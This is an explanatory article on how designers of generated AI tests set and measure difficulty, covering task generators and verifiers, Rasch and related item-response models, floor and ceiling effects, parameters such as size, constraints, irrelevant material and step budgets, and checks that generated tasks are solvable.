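# Controlling Difficulty in Generated Tests of AI Systems

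## What difficulty means in a generated test

A generated test is a program that produces new tasks for an AI system and checks the answers, whereas an ordinary benchmark is a fixed list of questions with stored answers. Fixed questions can leak into a model's training data, and they stop being useful once the best models can answer nearly all of them. Generating new tasks reduces leakage, and making the difficulty adjustable helps keep the test useful as models improve, provided the designer knows what the adjustment changes. People who build such tests use "difficulty" to mean several different quantities, and one can increase while another stays the same or decreases.

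### The parts of a generated test

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 families of tasks for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good outputs. Each family has an input template, a problem generator and a verifier, and the same parts make up a test. The template is fixed wording with blanks, the generator is a program that produces the values for the blanks, and the verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct.

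An instance is one concrete task. Difficulty parameters are the generator inputs that make instances easier or harder. A setting is a choice of value for every generator input, and a level is a named setting or group of settings, such as Easy or Hard. In RLVE, a single whole number, 0 or higher, sets the level.

The sorting task shows how a difficulty setting leads to a score. Someone picks a level, and the generator converts it into a list length of roughly 3 × 1.1^level, or 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. It draws the numbers at random, and the program inserts the list into the template. The model replies, and the verifier compares the reply with the output of a sorting program. An unreadable reply scores −1, and a list of the wrong length scores −0.5. Any other reply scores the share of correct positions raised to the tenth power, so a reply with nine of ten positions correct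 scores about 0.35. This partial credit helps training, but a test usually needs a pass or fail result for each attempt. The success rate at a setting is then the share of attempts that the verifier accepts.

The verifier need not be able to solve the task. In one RLVE family, the task is to find a route through a network of points joined by one-way links, visiting every point exactly once. The generator shuffles the points, links each one to the next, and then adds random extra links, so a solution always exists. Finding a route can take enormous computation as the network grows, while checking a proposed one takes a single pass along it.

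### A running example: scheduling deliveries

In a hypothetical test, an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) must schedule n deliveries under c constraints, such as delivering the pharmacy order before noon or keeping frozen goods off one van. The database also holds d irrelevant records, such as cancelled orders, and the agent has a limited number of steps. For example, the values could be n = 8, c = 3 and d = 40, with a limit of 60 steps.

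To make an instance, the generator first creates a valid schedule and hides it. It then writes 3 constraints that the hidden schedule satisfies, puts the 8 real orders and 40 irrelevant ones into the database, and fills in the template. When the agent stops or runs out of steps, the verifier checks the schedule in the database. It accepts any schedule that includes all 8 deliveries and satisfies all 3 constraints, even if it differs from the hidden one.

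Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe interactive tasks of this sort as partially observable Markov decision processes. In the delivery test, the state of this process is everything in the database, including the schedule so far. An action is a tool call, a transition rule fixes how the call changes the database, an observation is what the call returns, and the reward is the verifier's verdict. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the records it has looked up. The agent may therefore use steps opening irrelevant records and ruling them out, which is why d can matter.

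Suppose the agent attempts 100 instances and the verifier accepts 75. That 75% success rate depends on both the model and its harness, the surrounding software that supplies prompts, tools, memory handling and limits. A better search tool, for example, could raise the rate with no change to the deliveries. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, therefore count each pairing of a model with its harness as a separate agent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and the amount of computation allowed.

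### Structural, empirical and fitted difficulty

Structural difficulty is measured from the task itself, using features such as the number of deliveries, the size of a grid or the length of a list. It is easy to measure and is available before any system attempts the task. Zeng and colleagues justify their levels by arguing that harder problems contain easier ones. Anyone who can sort every list of 11 numbers can sort every list of 10, because adding a number smaller than all the others turns the shorter problem into the longer one. This argument supports an ordering only within one family of tasks, so level 5 in one family has no fixed relation to level 5 in another. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 families at once, raising each family's level as the model mastered it, the levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12.

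Empirical difficulty is how often specified systems or people fail, and it can differ greatly from what a puzzle's structure suggests. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, built a generated test of 15 puzzle types in English and Korean. They adjusted the generators until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached chosen success rates at Easy, Medium and Hard. In 7 of the 15 types, the obvious measure of size did not grow from Easy to Hard. One puzzle requires the Korean kinship term for a person reached through a chain of relations. The chain shrank from 4–5 links at Easy to 2–3 at Hard, yet the reference model's success fell from 77% to 31%. Ranking the levels by chain length would therefore have put them in the wrong order. The irrelevant dialogue around the chain also grew from 15 utterances to 112, and more of the relatives had Korean terms that are easy to confuse. Because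 all of this changed together, the result is not evidence that short chains are hard in themselves.

Empirical difficulty also depends on who is taking the test. On NOLLI's Korean cipher puzzle, GPT-5.5 solved 93.7% of the instances, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 5.7% and Qwen3.5-27B none. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that human ratings mostly capture what people find hard, which can differ from what current models find hard.

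Sun and colleagues also object to using the average failure rate across models. If half the weak agents that try one delivery setting fail, and half the strong agents that try another fail, the second setting is harder even though the failure rates match. Fitted difficulty accounts for this because a statistical model estimates the number from a whole table of successes and failures, allowing for the strength of each system.

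### The Rasch model

The simplest such model comes from educational testing, where Georg Rasch published it in 1960. It belongs to a family of methods called item response theory, and some papers list it as the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL. It gives each system one number, its ability, and each task one number, its difficulty, on the same scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

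The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The odds of success equal exp(ability − difficulty), and exp(1.1) is about 3, so every 1.1 of extra ability triples the odds. A gap of 2.2 gives odds of 9 to 1, or about 90% success. A gap of 1.1 gives 3 to 1, or 75%. At a gap of zero the odds are even, and at −1.1 they are 1 to 3, or 25%.

Applied to two invented agents and four delivery settings (all values illustrative), the model gives these success rates:

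| Difficulty of the setting | Agent A, ability 1.0 | Agent B, ability −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 90% | 75% |
| −0.1 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 25% | 10% |

An agent's success curve plots its success rate against difficulty. Under the Rasch model, the curve is a falling S that starts almost flat near 100%, slopes down, and ends almost flat near 0%. The sloping part is the agent's edge, the range of settings in which success goes from near-certain to rare. Agent B's curve is the same S shifted 1.1 to the left.

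Tasks can have different slopes. A two-parameter version of the model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a second number for each task, its discrimination. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) plots success on each task against ability, using the curve's horizontal position to show difficulty and its slope to show how sharply the task separates slightly weaker systems from slightly stronger ones. One of its tasks has a discrimination of about 2.45. A system 0.5 above that task's difficulty would have a 77% chance of success, compared with 62% under the Rasch model.

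Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer abilities and difficulties from pass rates. If an agent of known ability 1.0 passes 75% of the instances at a setting, the gap between ability and difficulty must be 1.1, so the difficulty is −0.1. The abilities are usually unknown too, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit the whole table. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the gaps, so the scale also needs a fixed zero point. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero. On their scale, an average agent in their pool passes a task of difficulty 0 half the time, and a different pool would move the zero.

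The fit also needs systems of widely different strength. For most of the benchmarks they studied, Sun and colleagues chose 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and ran each up to 32 times on every question. Once they had estimated the models' abilities, they could place a new question on the same scale by estimating only its difficulty. This method suits a generator because it can always produce another setting.

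### What a fitted difficulty can absorb

Researchers in education value item response theory because its results depend less on who took the test. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025), which fits the Rasch model to schoolchildren's answers, describes the theory as "less sample dependent". The results still depend partly on the sample, and the language models in a table of results are rarely a designed sample. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and finds that only 869 are distinct, from 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper judges the duplication harmless for the difficulty estimates, but the scale still describes the population of models on that leaderboard.

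A question's fitted difficulty also changes when its presentation changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits difficulties separately for different language versions of the same questions, then compares the rankings. The average correlation was 0.50 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.52 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1. Noise in the estimates would lower these correlations somewhat, so the true agreement may be higher. Even so, it would be rash to reuse a difficulty fitted in one language for another without testing again.

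Faults in the task are more serious, because the Rasch model can only represent them as difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer warn that fitted difficulty may reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict the verifier is, how familiar the material is, and noise. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks that OpenAI audited. Agents passed the first task in only 9% of attempts, and its fitted difficulty was 2.58, among the hardest tenth of the set. The audit had flagged it for information missing from the prompt. Agents passed the second task in 72% of attempts, and its fitted difficulty was −2.35, but the audit had discussed it as a case of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the material in training. These examples show that a task can have a high fitted difficulty because it is badly specified, or a low one because models have seen it before,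 but two cases cannot show how common such faults are.

The delivery generator could fail in the same way. If a bug dropped one constraint from the agent's instructions but the verifier still enforced it, nearly every agent would fail, and the fitted difficulty of that setting would be very high. A confound is anything that changes along with difficulty and could explain the result instead, and we cannot detect one from the fitted number alone.

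### Floors, ceilings and the need for a range

A test can't distinguish between two systems that both score 0% or both score 100%. Testers call the first case the floor effect and the second the ceiling effect, and the success curve explains both. At an illustrative difficulty of 7, the Rasch model predicts that agent A from the table succeeds about once in 400 attempts and agent B about once in 1,200. In 100 attempts each, both will most likely score zero. At a difficulty of 0.45, halfway between their abilities, A would score about 63% and B about 37%.

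NOLLI has a floor effect on its Korean cipher puzzle, where six of its 15 models scored 0.0%. Those six scored between 0% and about 36% on the English cipher, so at least some of them differ in their ability to solve English ciphers, though that ranking might not carry over to the Korean puzzle, which is a separate task. A floor can also make comparisons between languages misleading. The Korean model Mi:dm-2.0 scored zero on the cipher in both languages, which a careless reader could take as equal skill in English and Korean. Choi and colleagues left the three models with overall scores below 3% out of their language comparisons.

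Ceilings are common in older benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, which they define as occurring when a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the top models as scores approach the highest level observed. They divide the difference between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that difference. A small result means that the ranking could be noise. Nearly half the benchmarks showed saturation. The measure can also indicate saturation when the leading models cluster at a low score, which they note does not mean that any model has solved the task. A ceiling can also be below 100%. If a bug left 6 of 100 delivery instances without a valid schedule, a perfect agent would score 94%.

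A test therefore needs settings on both sides of each system's edge, and several within it. Very hard settings alone are not enough. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that tasks far beyond the best current systems may fail to distinguish between systems. Two clusters of settings with nothing in between are not enough either. Sun and colleagues rescaled the fitted difficulties in 25 benchmarks to run from 0 to 1 and found that eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.1. They also prove that a benchmark can completely fail to detect an improvement confined to a stretch no wider than its largest gap, however many times the tester repeats the questions. Benchmarks with many questions can still have wide gaps. HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, had a gap of 0.165.

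An average score also depends on how many instances are at each difficulty level. Suppose two delivery agents both pass 95% of Easy instances, but the first passes 60% of Hard ones and the second passes 30%. Their average scores differ by 3 points on a test with 90 Easy instances and 10 Hard ones, and by 15 points on a test with 50 of each. Reporting the success rate at each level lets readers choose the mix that matches their own use.

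## Choosing the parameters that make a task harder

To place settings on both sides of a system's edge, a designer has to decide which generator inputs to change. Most inputs control the size of the task, its constraints and clues, the irrelevant material around it, or the depth of the procedure that solves it. Choi and colleagues sort NOLLI's difficulty parameters in this way, and several of their generators change more than one kind at once. These are some of the values they chose:

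| Kind of parameter | Puzzle | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Causal graph | 25–31 events | 46–58 events |
| Size | Cryptarithmetic (English) | 6-letter words | 8-letter words |
| Constraints and information | Sudoku | 41 cells filled in | 33 cells filled in |
| Constraints and information | Yacht Dice | best play beats greedy play by 0–8 points | by 30 points or more |
| Irrelevant material | Spreadsheet queries | no irrelevant columns | 11 irrelevant columns |
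| Irrelevant material | Kinship | 15 irrelevant utterances | 112 irrelevant utterances |
| Depth of procedure | Cipher (English) | 1 layer | 2 layers |
| Depth of procedure | Time | 34% of instances need a 60-day calendar cycle | 91% |

### Size

Size parameters add more of the same material. In NOLLI's causal-graph puzzle, a model reads rules about which events trigger which others, and after what delay, then counts the events that have happened by a certain time. The Hard level has nearly twice as many events as the Easy level, though the generator also links them more densely.

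Some puzzles can be made larger in more than one way. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) generates zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match objects with their attributes, such as the residents of a row of houses with their jobs and hobbies. The generator sets the number of objects and of attributes per object. Bruun and Smart tested two models on Danish puzzles about open sandwiches with different ingredients. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, solved 36% of the puzzles with 2 sandwiches and 3 attributes. The stronger o3-mini fell to a similar rate, 42%, only at 4 sandwiches and 5 attributes. Size has no upper limit, so increasing it is a convenient way to keep a test useful as models improve.

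### Constraints and withheld information

A generator can also make a task harder without changing its size by giving the solver less information. NOLLI's Sudoku grid is always 9 × 9, but the Hard level starts with 33 filled cells instead of 41. With fewer filled cells, fewer of the empty ones have an obvious value, so the solver has to combine more clues to make progress.

Removing clues makes Sudoku harder only because every NOLLI puzzle has exactly one solution. If the verifier accepted any valid completion, removing clues would eventually make Sudoku easier, because an empty grid has an enormous number of valid completions and a simple shifting pattern produces one.

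Constraints can also make a shortcut fail. In Yacht Dice, the model assigns twelve dice rolls to twelve scoring categories to get the highest total. A greedy player takes the rolls in order and puts each in the best category still available. At Easy, the greedy total is within 8 points of the best total and sometimes matches it, but at Hard it is at least 30 points lower. Both levels use twelve rolls, though at Hard the model must also give the scores of eight rounds instead of two.

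### Irrelevant material

Bruun and Smart add "red herrings" to their zebra puzzles. In a puzzle about houses, for example, one clue states that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs. They tested o3-mini on sandwich puzzles with zero, one and five red herrings. Averaged over all puzzle sizes, one red herring lowered its success rate by 0.9 percentage points and five lowered it by 3.2. The effect was concentrated in the large puzzles. In those with 4 sandwiches and 5 attributes, five red herrings lowered the success rate by 15 points, with a standard error of 7.

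Bruun and Smart also compare their results with an earlier English zebra benchmark, on which o3-mini solved 88% of large puzzles. They attribute the whole difference to red herrings, but by their own numbers red herrings account for about 15 of the 46 points between 88% and 42%. Other differences probably contributed, since the earlier figure averages over several sizes and the newer puzzles use more types of clue.

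### Depth of procedure

Depth parameters add operations to a task. In NOLLI's English cipher puzzle, the model gets a coded text, along with the method and keyword that produced it, and must recover the original. At Easy, the method is a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a repeating keyword. At Hard, the generator also rearranges the letters, so the model has to undo two operations in the right order.

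Including more instances of a deeper type also raises the average depth. The Time puzzle asks for a calendar date, and some instances require the model to work out a position in the traditional Korean 60-day cycle. These make up 34% of instances at Easy and 91% at Hard. The reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77% at Easy and 19% at Hard.

A level built by mixing instance types may contain no instance of intermediate difficulty. Suppose a model solves every ordinary Time instance and a tenth of those that need the cycle. The mix alone would give it 69% at Easy and 18% at Hard, close to the measured rates. The model would score 46% on a Medium level with 60% cycle instances, although it would find each instance either easy or very hard. Reporting success separately for each type would show this split.

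### Size as a guide to difficulty

In 7 of NOLLI's 15 puzzle types, the obvious size measure did not grow from Easy to Hard. It either stayed fixed or moved both up and down in 5 of these, and it shrank in the other 2.

In two of the tasks, one part gets shorter as the difficulty increases. The English cipher's answer shrinks from 20–24 characters at Easy to 6–10 at Hard, yet the reference model's success fell by 52 points as the second layer was added. In Kinship, the chain of relations gets shorter while the irrelevant conversation grows.

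The count of 7 in 15 depends on which measure of size a designer considers obvious. As the tasks get harder, Kinship has fewer links but more words, while Sudoku has the same number of cells but more empty ones, up from 40 to 48. The designers also adjusted each generator to reach chosen success rates, using whichever parameters worked. Their result therefore shows that a task can get harder without its visible size growing, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size when everything else stays the same.

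In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), the variety of a puzzle predicted solve rates better than the length of its solution did. Waugh ran 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 varieties, all made by people and checked by a solver. Variety alone accounted for 24% of the variation in solve rates between puzzles, while the number of moves in the solution, the obvious measure of size, accounted for only 9% (an adjusted R² of 0.092).

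The better predictor was the compression ratio of the list of moves, which Waugh calculates by dividing the list's size after compression with a standard program by its original size. This ratio accounted for 38.5% of the variation. A low ratio means that the moves repeat a pattern, which a model might extend once it has found the start, whereas a high ratio means that the model must decide each move separately. (Waugh's explanation swaps "high" and "low", contradicting the definition, but the intended claim is that repetitive solutions are easier.) Adding the grid's area to the ratio raised the figure only to 41.5%, and adding the variety as well raised it to 62%.

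These percentages come from single runs without confidence intervals. For 49% of the puzzles, no model found a solution, so the solve rate cannot show differences in difficulty among them. Compression programs also work better on long inputs, so the ratio partly reflects length. Even so, the result suggests a useful parameter for generators, which usually know a solution in advance. The delivery generator could keep the number of orders fixed and vary the amount of repetition in the schedule, from one van visiting the same street all morning to every order going to a different district.

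### Parameters that reverse

Increasing a parameter can make a task harder and then easier again. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can take values that satisfy every clause in a list. In 3-SAT, each clause has three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) describes the main parameter, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Nearly all randomly generated formulas have a solution at low ratios, and nearly none do at high ratios. The share with a solution drops sharply around a ratio of about 4.267, where it is half.

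Solvers also do the most work near this point. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports how often a modern solver had to guess a variable's value in formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses rose with the ratio of clauses to variables, peaked near 4.26, and fell again. With few clauses, most guesses lead to a solution, and with many, a bad guess soon causes a contradiction, so the solver can abandon it early. Near the peak, contradictions appear late, so the solver searches for a long time before abandoning a bad guess. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) accordingly labels the regions below and above the threshold as easy and the region around it as hard. For 75 variables, the peak comes at about 320 clauses, so raising the number to 600 to make the test harder would make it easier for the solver.

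NOLLI includes a SAT puzzle about suspects who are each guilty or innocent. Its levels move away from the 3-SAT peak:

| Level | Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 36–54 | 4–6 |
| Medium | 11 | 56–88 | about 5–8 |
| Hard | 14 | 115–170 | about 8–12 |

The reference model's success on the English puzzles fell from the band around 75% to the band around 25%, even though the Hard level would be well inside the easy region for a solver if the random 3-SAT pattern carried over.

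The comparison is inexact because the threshold applies to random formulas that have three alternatives per clause and may have no solution. NOLLI's published example mixes clauses of three and four alternatives, and NOLLI's generator keeps only puzzles with one solution. A clause with three alternatives rules out an eighth of all possible assignments, while one with four rules out a sixteenth, so the threshold ratio is higher for longer clauses.

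Both levels are also easy for a solver, because fourteen variables allow only 16,384 assignments and a program can try them all almost instantly. A language model, however, has to read up to 170 sentences and check its answer against each one. More clauses may add to that work even when they would help a solver discard bad guesses. NOLLI's levels cannot confirm this explanation because variables and clauses increased together. A direct test would fix the number of variables, change only the number of clauses, and accept any satisfying answer. If the model's success rate fell and then recovered as the number of clauses grew, difficulty for the model would follow the same pattern as difficulty for a solver. If the success rate kept falling, the number of clauses to read and check would be the more likely cause.

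Past some point, adding constraints to the delivery test could also make it easier. Three constraints leave many valid schedules, but thirty, all taken from the hidden schedule, might fix the van and hour of nearly every order, so the agent could copy the schedule from its instructions.

### Parameters for agents

Tasks for agents have additional parameters because an agent acts over many steps, uses tools and often serves a user. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, train agents in an environment where an 8-billion-parameter language model simulates both the user and the tools. They vary the number of tools from 1 to 10, the number of expected tool calls from 1 to 3, the length of the conversation, the detail of the agent's standing instructions, the user's expertise and the clarity of the request. They also make the scoring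 stricter, first checking whether the agent met the user's intent and then adding criteria, the last of which is efficiency. Stricter scoring suits training, but in a test it changes what counts as success, so difficulty levels scored by different criteria are hard to compare.

The number of tools is an unreliable parameter because its effect depends on what the tools do. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) represents an agent's environment as a graph in which tools connect pieces of information. A program edits the graph and updates the tools and data to match, so that tasks remain possible. One type of edit adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. Another adds a shortcut, such as a single tool that returns a customer's purchase history, which previously took several calls. A third removes tools. The first two types add tools, but a shortcut can make some tasks easier.

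The horizon is the number of steps a task needs, and the step budget is the number the agent may take. The difference between them limits how many mistakes or detours the agent can make and still finish. Suppose that in the delivery test each of 8 orders takes one step to look up and one to schedule, or 16 steps in total (illustrative). With a budget of 60, the agent has 44 steps to spare. A careless agent that opens every irrelevant record, at one step each, still finishes when there are 40 but runs out of steps when there are 50. Success could therefore drop suddenly between two similar settings, and changing the budget would change the number of irrelevant records at which the drop occurs.

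Randomness lowers the highest score that any agent can reach. If each of the 8 bookings had a 5% chance of failing permanently, a perfect agent would complete the schedule only 66% of the time (0.95^8). A designer who adds randomness therefore needs to know how often the best possible agent would succeed.

### Harder interaction with the same solution

Ambiguous requests pose a different problem because they can become so vague that no answer is clearly right. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by fixing the correct sequence of tool calls before making the task harder. It extends τ²-Bench, a test in which the agent acts as a customer-service representative for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a second language model plays the customer. An attempt passes if the database ends in the right state.

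The method starts from the tool calls. A program samples plausible sequences of tools and selects a varied subset. A language model then writes a customer request and database records that require each sequence, keeping the request clear at first. Next, a model looks for points where an agent could go wrong. It adds misleading records to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats, and rewrites the customer's instructions so that the customer may be vague, give wrong information at first, or ask for something that company policy forbids. The correct sequence of calls stays the same.

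Keren and colleagues tested two agents on the clear and the harder versions of airline and retail tasks. Success was 36–55% lower when Gemini 3 rewrote the tasks and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 did. Because both versions require the same calls, the extra failures come from the interaction and the misleading records. Success was also 30% lower on the half of the tasks with longer call sequences than on the half with shorter ones, and 43% lower on the half with the larger share of calls that change the database. These last two comparisons are between different tasks, so the longer tasks may also be the ones with a larger share of such calls.

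Every harder task has to remain solvable. Before accepting a harder task, the method gives a checking agent the correct calls in shuffled order with some details removed, and rejects the task if that agent fails. If no harder version passes, the method keeps the original, so a few tasks may be no harder than before. On older tasks with known faults, the check rejected all 8 faulty airline tasks. Its published accuracy on retail tasks implies that it accepted about 2 of 9 faulty ones. That is tolerable when most tasks are sound, but a generator that produced many faulty tasks would need a stricter check. Keren and colleagues also inspected all 15 tasks that no agent had solved and judged them valid.

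The simulated customer also affects difficulty. On the harder airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 34% of the time when another copy of the model played the customer and 56% when GPT-5.2 did. The effect was reversed when GPT-5.2 was the agent, which succeeded 49% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer and 34% with another copy of GPT-5.2. Chance may explain part of these differences because there are only 50 airline tasks, but a test should still use the same simulated user at every difficulty level being compared.

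### Raising parameters together or separately

The simplest way to produce levels is to raise everything at once. Berseth and colleagues (2026), in *Agentick*, do this for 37 grid-world tasks at four levels. In one task, an agent collects coloured keys to open matching doors, and higher levels have larger grids, more pairs of keys and doors, and more backtracking. Other tasks add faster obstacles, noisier observations or tighter step budgets. The table shows average success over all the tasks, with 25 instances per task and level:

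| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | .494 | .332 | .223 | .189 |
| PPO | .606 | .277 | .160 | .104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .445 | .259 | .110 | .098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | .647 | .467 | .369 | .303 |

PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error. The fine-tuned model learned from 250,000 examples of moves by programs written to solve the tasks. All four agents do worse at each higher level, so the combined parameters rank the levels in the intended order of difficulty on average.

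The ranking of the agents, however, changes. PPO beats GPT-5 mini at Easy, .606 to .494, but loses at Expert, .104 to .189. Under the Rasch model this could not happen, because the agent with the higher ability is ahead at every difficulty. But Berseth and colleagues trained a separate PPO agent for every task and level, 148 in total, and gave each 2 million steps of practice. PPO's decline therefore shows how much harder each level is to learn from scratch with that much practice, while GPT-5 mini is the same model throughout and had no practice. The inputs also differed, with PPO seeing pixels and GPT-5 mini seeing text. Any claim that one of them copes better with difficulty would have to account for these differences.

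Difficulty levels that raise several parameters at once also don't show which change caused a failure. An agent that fails the Expert version of the key puzzle may be unable to handle the larger grid, the extra doors or the backtracking. Raising one parameter at a time isolates the cause, but it can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a designer who tested red herrings only on small zebra puzzles would have wrongly concluded that they hardly affect o3-mini's performance.

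A grid of settings avoids both problems. Three values each for deliveries, constraints and irrelevant records make 27 settings, and the designer can see the effect of each parameter at every value of the others. When a full grid is too large to run, a random selection of settings also keeps the parameters from always changing together. Tang and colleagues similarly use one master level, from 1 to 100, to control most of their parameters, but half the time their program draws several of them at random from the range allowed at that level. They do this to vary the training tasks, because otherwise detailed instructions would always come with an expert user.

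### Estimating each parameter's contribution

Results from such a grid can show how much each parameter contributes. The Rasch model gives every setting its own difficulty, with no account of where the difficulty comes from. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, instead calculates a setting's difficulty from its features:

difficulty = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

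The Rasch formula then gives the chance of success, as before. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the weights come from the data and are the same for all systems and tasks.

For the delivery test, suppose the fitted equation is (all values illustrative):

difficulty = −2.0 + 0.15n + 0.3c + 0.02d

With n = 10 deliveries, c = 4 constraints and d = 20 irrelevant records, the difficulty is −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.1, so a system of ability 0 succeeds about 25% of the time. The weights also make the parameters comparable. One extra constraint adds as much difficulty as 2 extra deliveries or 15 extra irrelevant records. The equation can also predict the difficulty of settings that nobody has run, although predictions far outside the tested range are risky.

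A weight can be estimated by changing one parameter while holding the others fixed. If n stays at 10 and d at 20 while c rises from 4 to 8, and the same system's success rate falls from 25% to 9%, its log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) fall from −1.1 to about −2.3. That drop of 1.2 over four added constraints gives c a weight of 0.3 per constraint. In practice, a logistic regression estimates all the weights at once from every attempt, with a separate ability for each system. With data from only one system, the regression can still estimate the weights, but it can't separate the constant from that system's ability.

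The regression cannot separate the parameters' effects if the parameters always rise together. Suppose the only levels are (n = 5, c = 2, d = 10), (10, 4, 20) and (15, 6, 30). Each step up adds 1.55 to the difficulty, of which deliveries contribute 0.75, constraints 0.6 and irrelevant records 0.2. But any other split that adds up to 1.55 fits the results equally well, including one that attributes the whole increase to constraints. More attempts at these three levels would not help, so the designer needs settings in which the parameters vary independently.

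Measuring difficulty in log-odds also helps avoid misleading comparisons of percentages. Red herrings lowered o3-mini's success rate on the largest zebra puzzles from about 57% to 42%, an increase in difficulty of 0.6 in log-odds. The same increase would lower a success rate of 98% only to about 96%. Red herrings may therefore add similar difficulty to small and large puzzles, but the effect is hard to see in the small ones because success rates there are close to 100%.

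The equation assumes that each extra unit of a parameter adds the same amount of difficulty, and that the effect of one parameter doesn't depend on the others. The first assumption fails for SAT, where adding clauses can make a problem harder up to a point and then easier. The second fails for the step budget, because irrelevant records matter far more when few steps are left. A designer can add a term such as c² for a curve or n × d for a combination. To check whether these terms are needed, the designer can fit a separate Rasch difficulty for every setting and compare it with the equation's prediction. Large differences show where the equation is missing something.

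Another limitation is that the model assigns each system a single ability. If one delivery agent handles constraints well and another ignores irrelevant records well, no common set of weights will describe both. *General Scales* points out that a model with one ability per system cannot produce a profile of separate abilities.

Weights fitted to existing questions may also reflect something that merely accompanies the feature. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, fitted Rasch difficulties to the answers of thousands of language models, then had another model propose reasons why some questions were harder. In a set of school mathematics problems, the 1% of questions with a faulty reference answer were 3.7 units harder than the rest, the largest difference among the leading explanations. Logic questions that required putting five or more items in order were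 1.4 units harder. To test whether such features cause difficulty, Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove them and measured the difficulty again. The difficulty changed in the expected direction.

A generator makes this kind of experiment easy to run. It can produce two delivery instances with the same hidden schedule, orders and irrelevant records, and give one an extra constraint. The difference in success rate over many such pairs measures how much difficulty the constraint adds at that setting.

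## Building the easy end: solvable tasks and simple baselines

A comparison of two delivery settings means little if some instances have no valid schedule, or if a program that ignores the constraints passes half of them. The designer can check for both faults before testing any agent. Solvability is the first check because a low score is hard to interpret when some tasks are impossible, as some River Crossing puzzles were in a 2025 test.

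### Checking that a solution exists

A generator can guarantee that an instance is solvable by building it around a solution. The delivery generator does this by hiding a valid schedule and writing only constraints that the schedule satisfies. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in a puzzle called MaxSatSearch, where a model proposes true-or-false values for a set of variables and learns only how many hidden conditions they satisfy. At least one set of values always satisfies every condition, so the highest possible score is known and the paper can report each result as a share of it.

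A hidden solution doesn't prove that the finished task is sound. If the agent's instructions omitted a constraint, as in the earlier example, the hidden schedule would still satisfy the verifier and the bug would go unnoticed. A solver should therefore work from the finished instance, with the same instructions as the agent, rather than from the generator's internal data. Some of its schedules would then break the missing constraint and fail, exposing the bug. The designer should also submit schedules that each break one constraint, to confirm that the verifier rejects them.

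The right solver depends on the puzzle. Choi and colleagues use these methods in NOLLI:

| Method | What the program does | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Fills in one value at a time and undoes a choice that breaks a rule | Sudoku, Inequality, Cryptarithmetic |
| Constraint propagation | Repeatedly fills in whatever the rules force | Minesweeper |
| Exhaustive filtering | Lists every possible answer and deletes those that contradict a clue | Number Baseball, SAT |
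| Optimal assignment or simulation | Finds the best-scoring combination, or follows the rules step by step | Yacht Dice, causal graph, spreadsheet queries |
| Direct computation | Applies the known procedure | Cipher, Kinship, Time and three others |

Exhaustive filtering works only when there are few possible answers. In the Easy version of Number Baseball, the model deduces a secret number with seven different digits, and there are at most 604,800 of those. But 8 delivery orders can be scheduled in about 5 billion ways if there are 20 time slots (an illustrative figure) and each slot takes one order, so backtracking would be more practical for that task.

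### Checking that the answer is unique

Whether an instance needs a unique solution depends on the verifier. The delivery verifier accepts any valid schedule, so an instance can have several solutions. NOLLI's verifier compares the model's answer with a single stored one, so Choi and colleagues reject every candidate puzzle with more than one solution. A solver checks for this by continuing to search after it finds the first solution and stopping if it finds a second.

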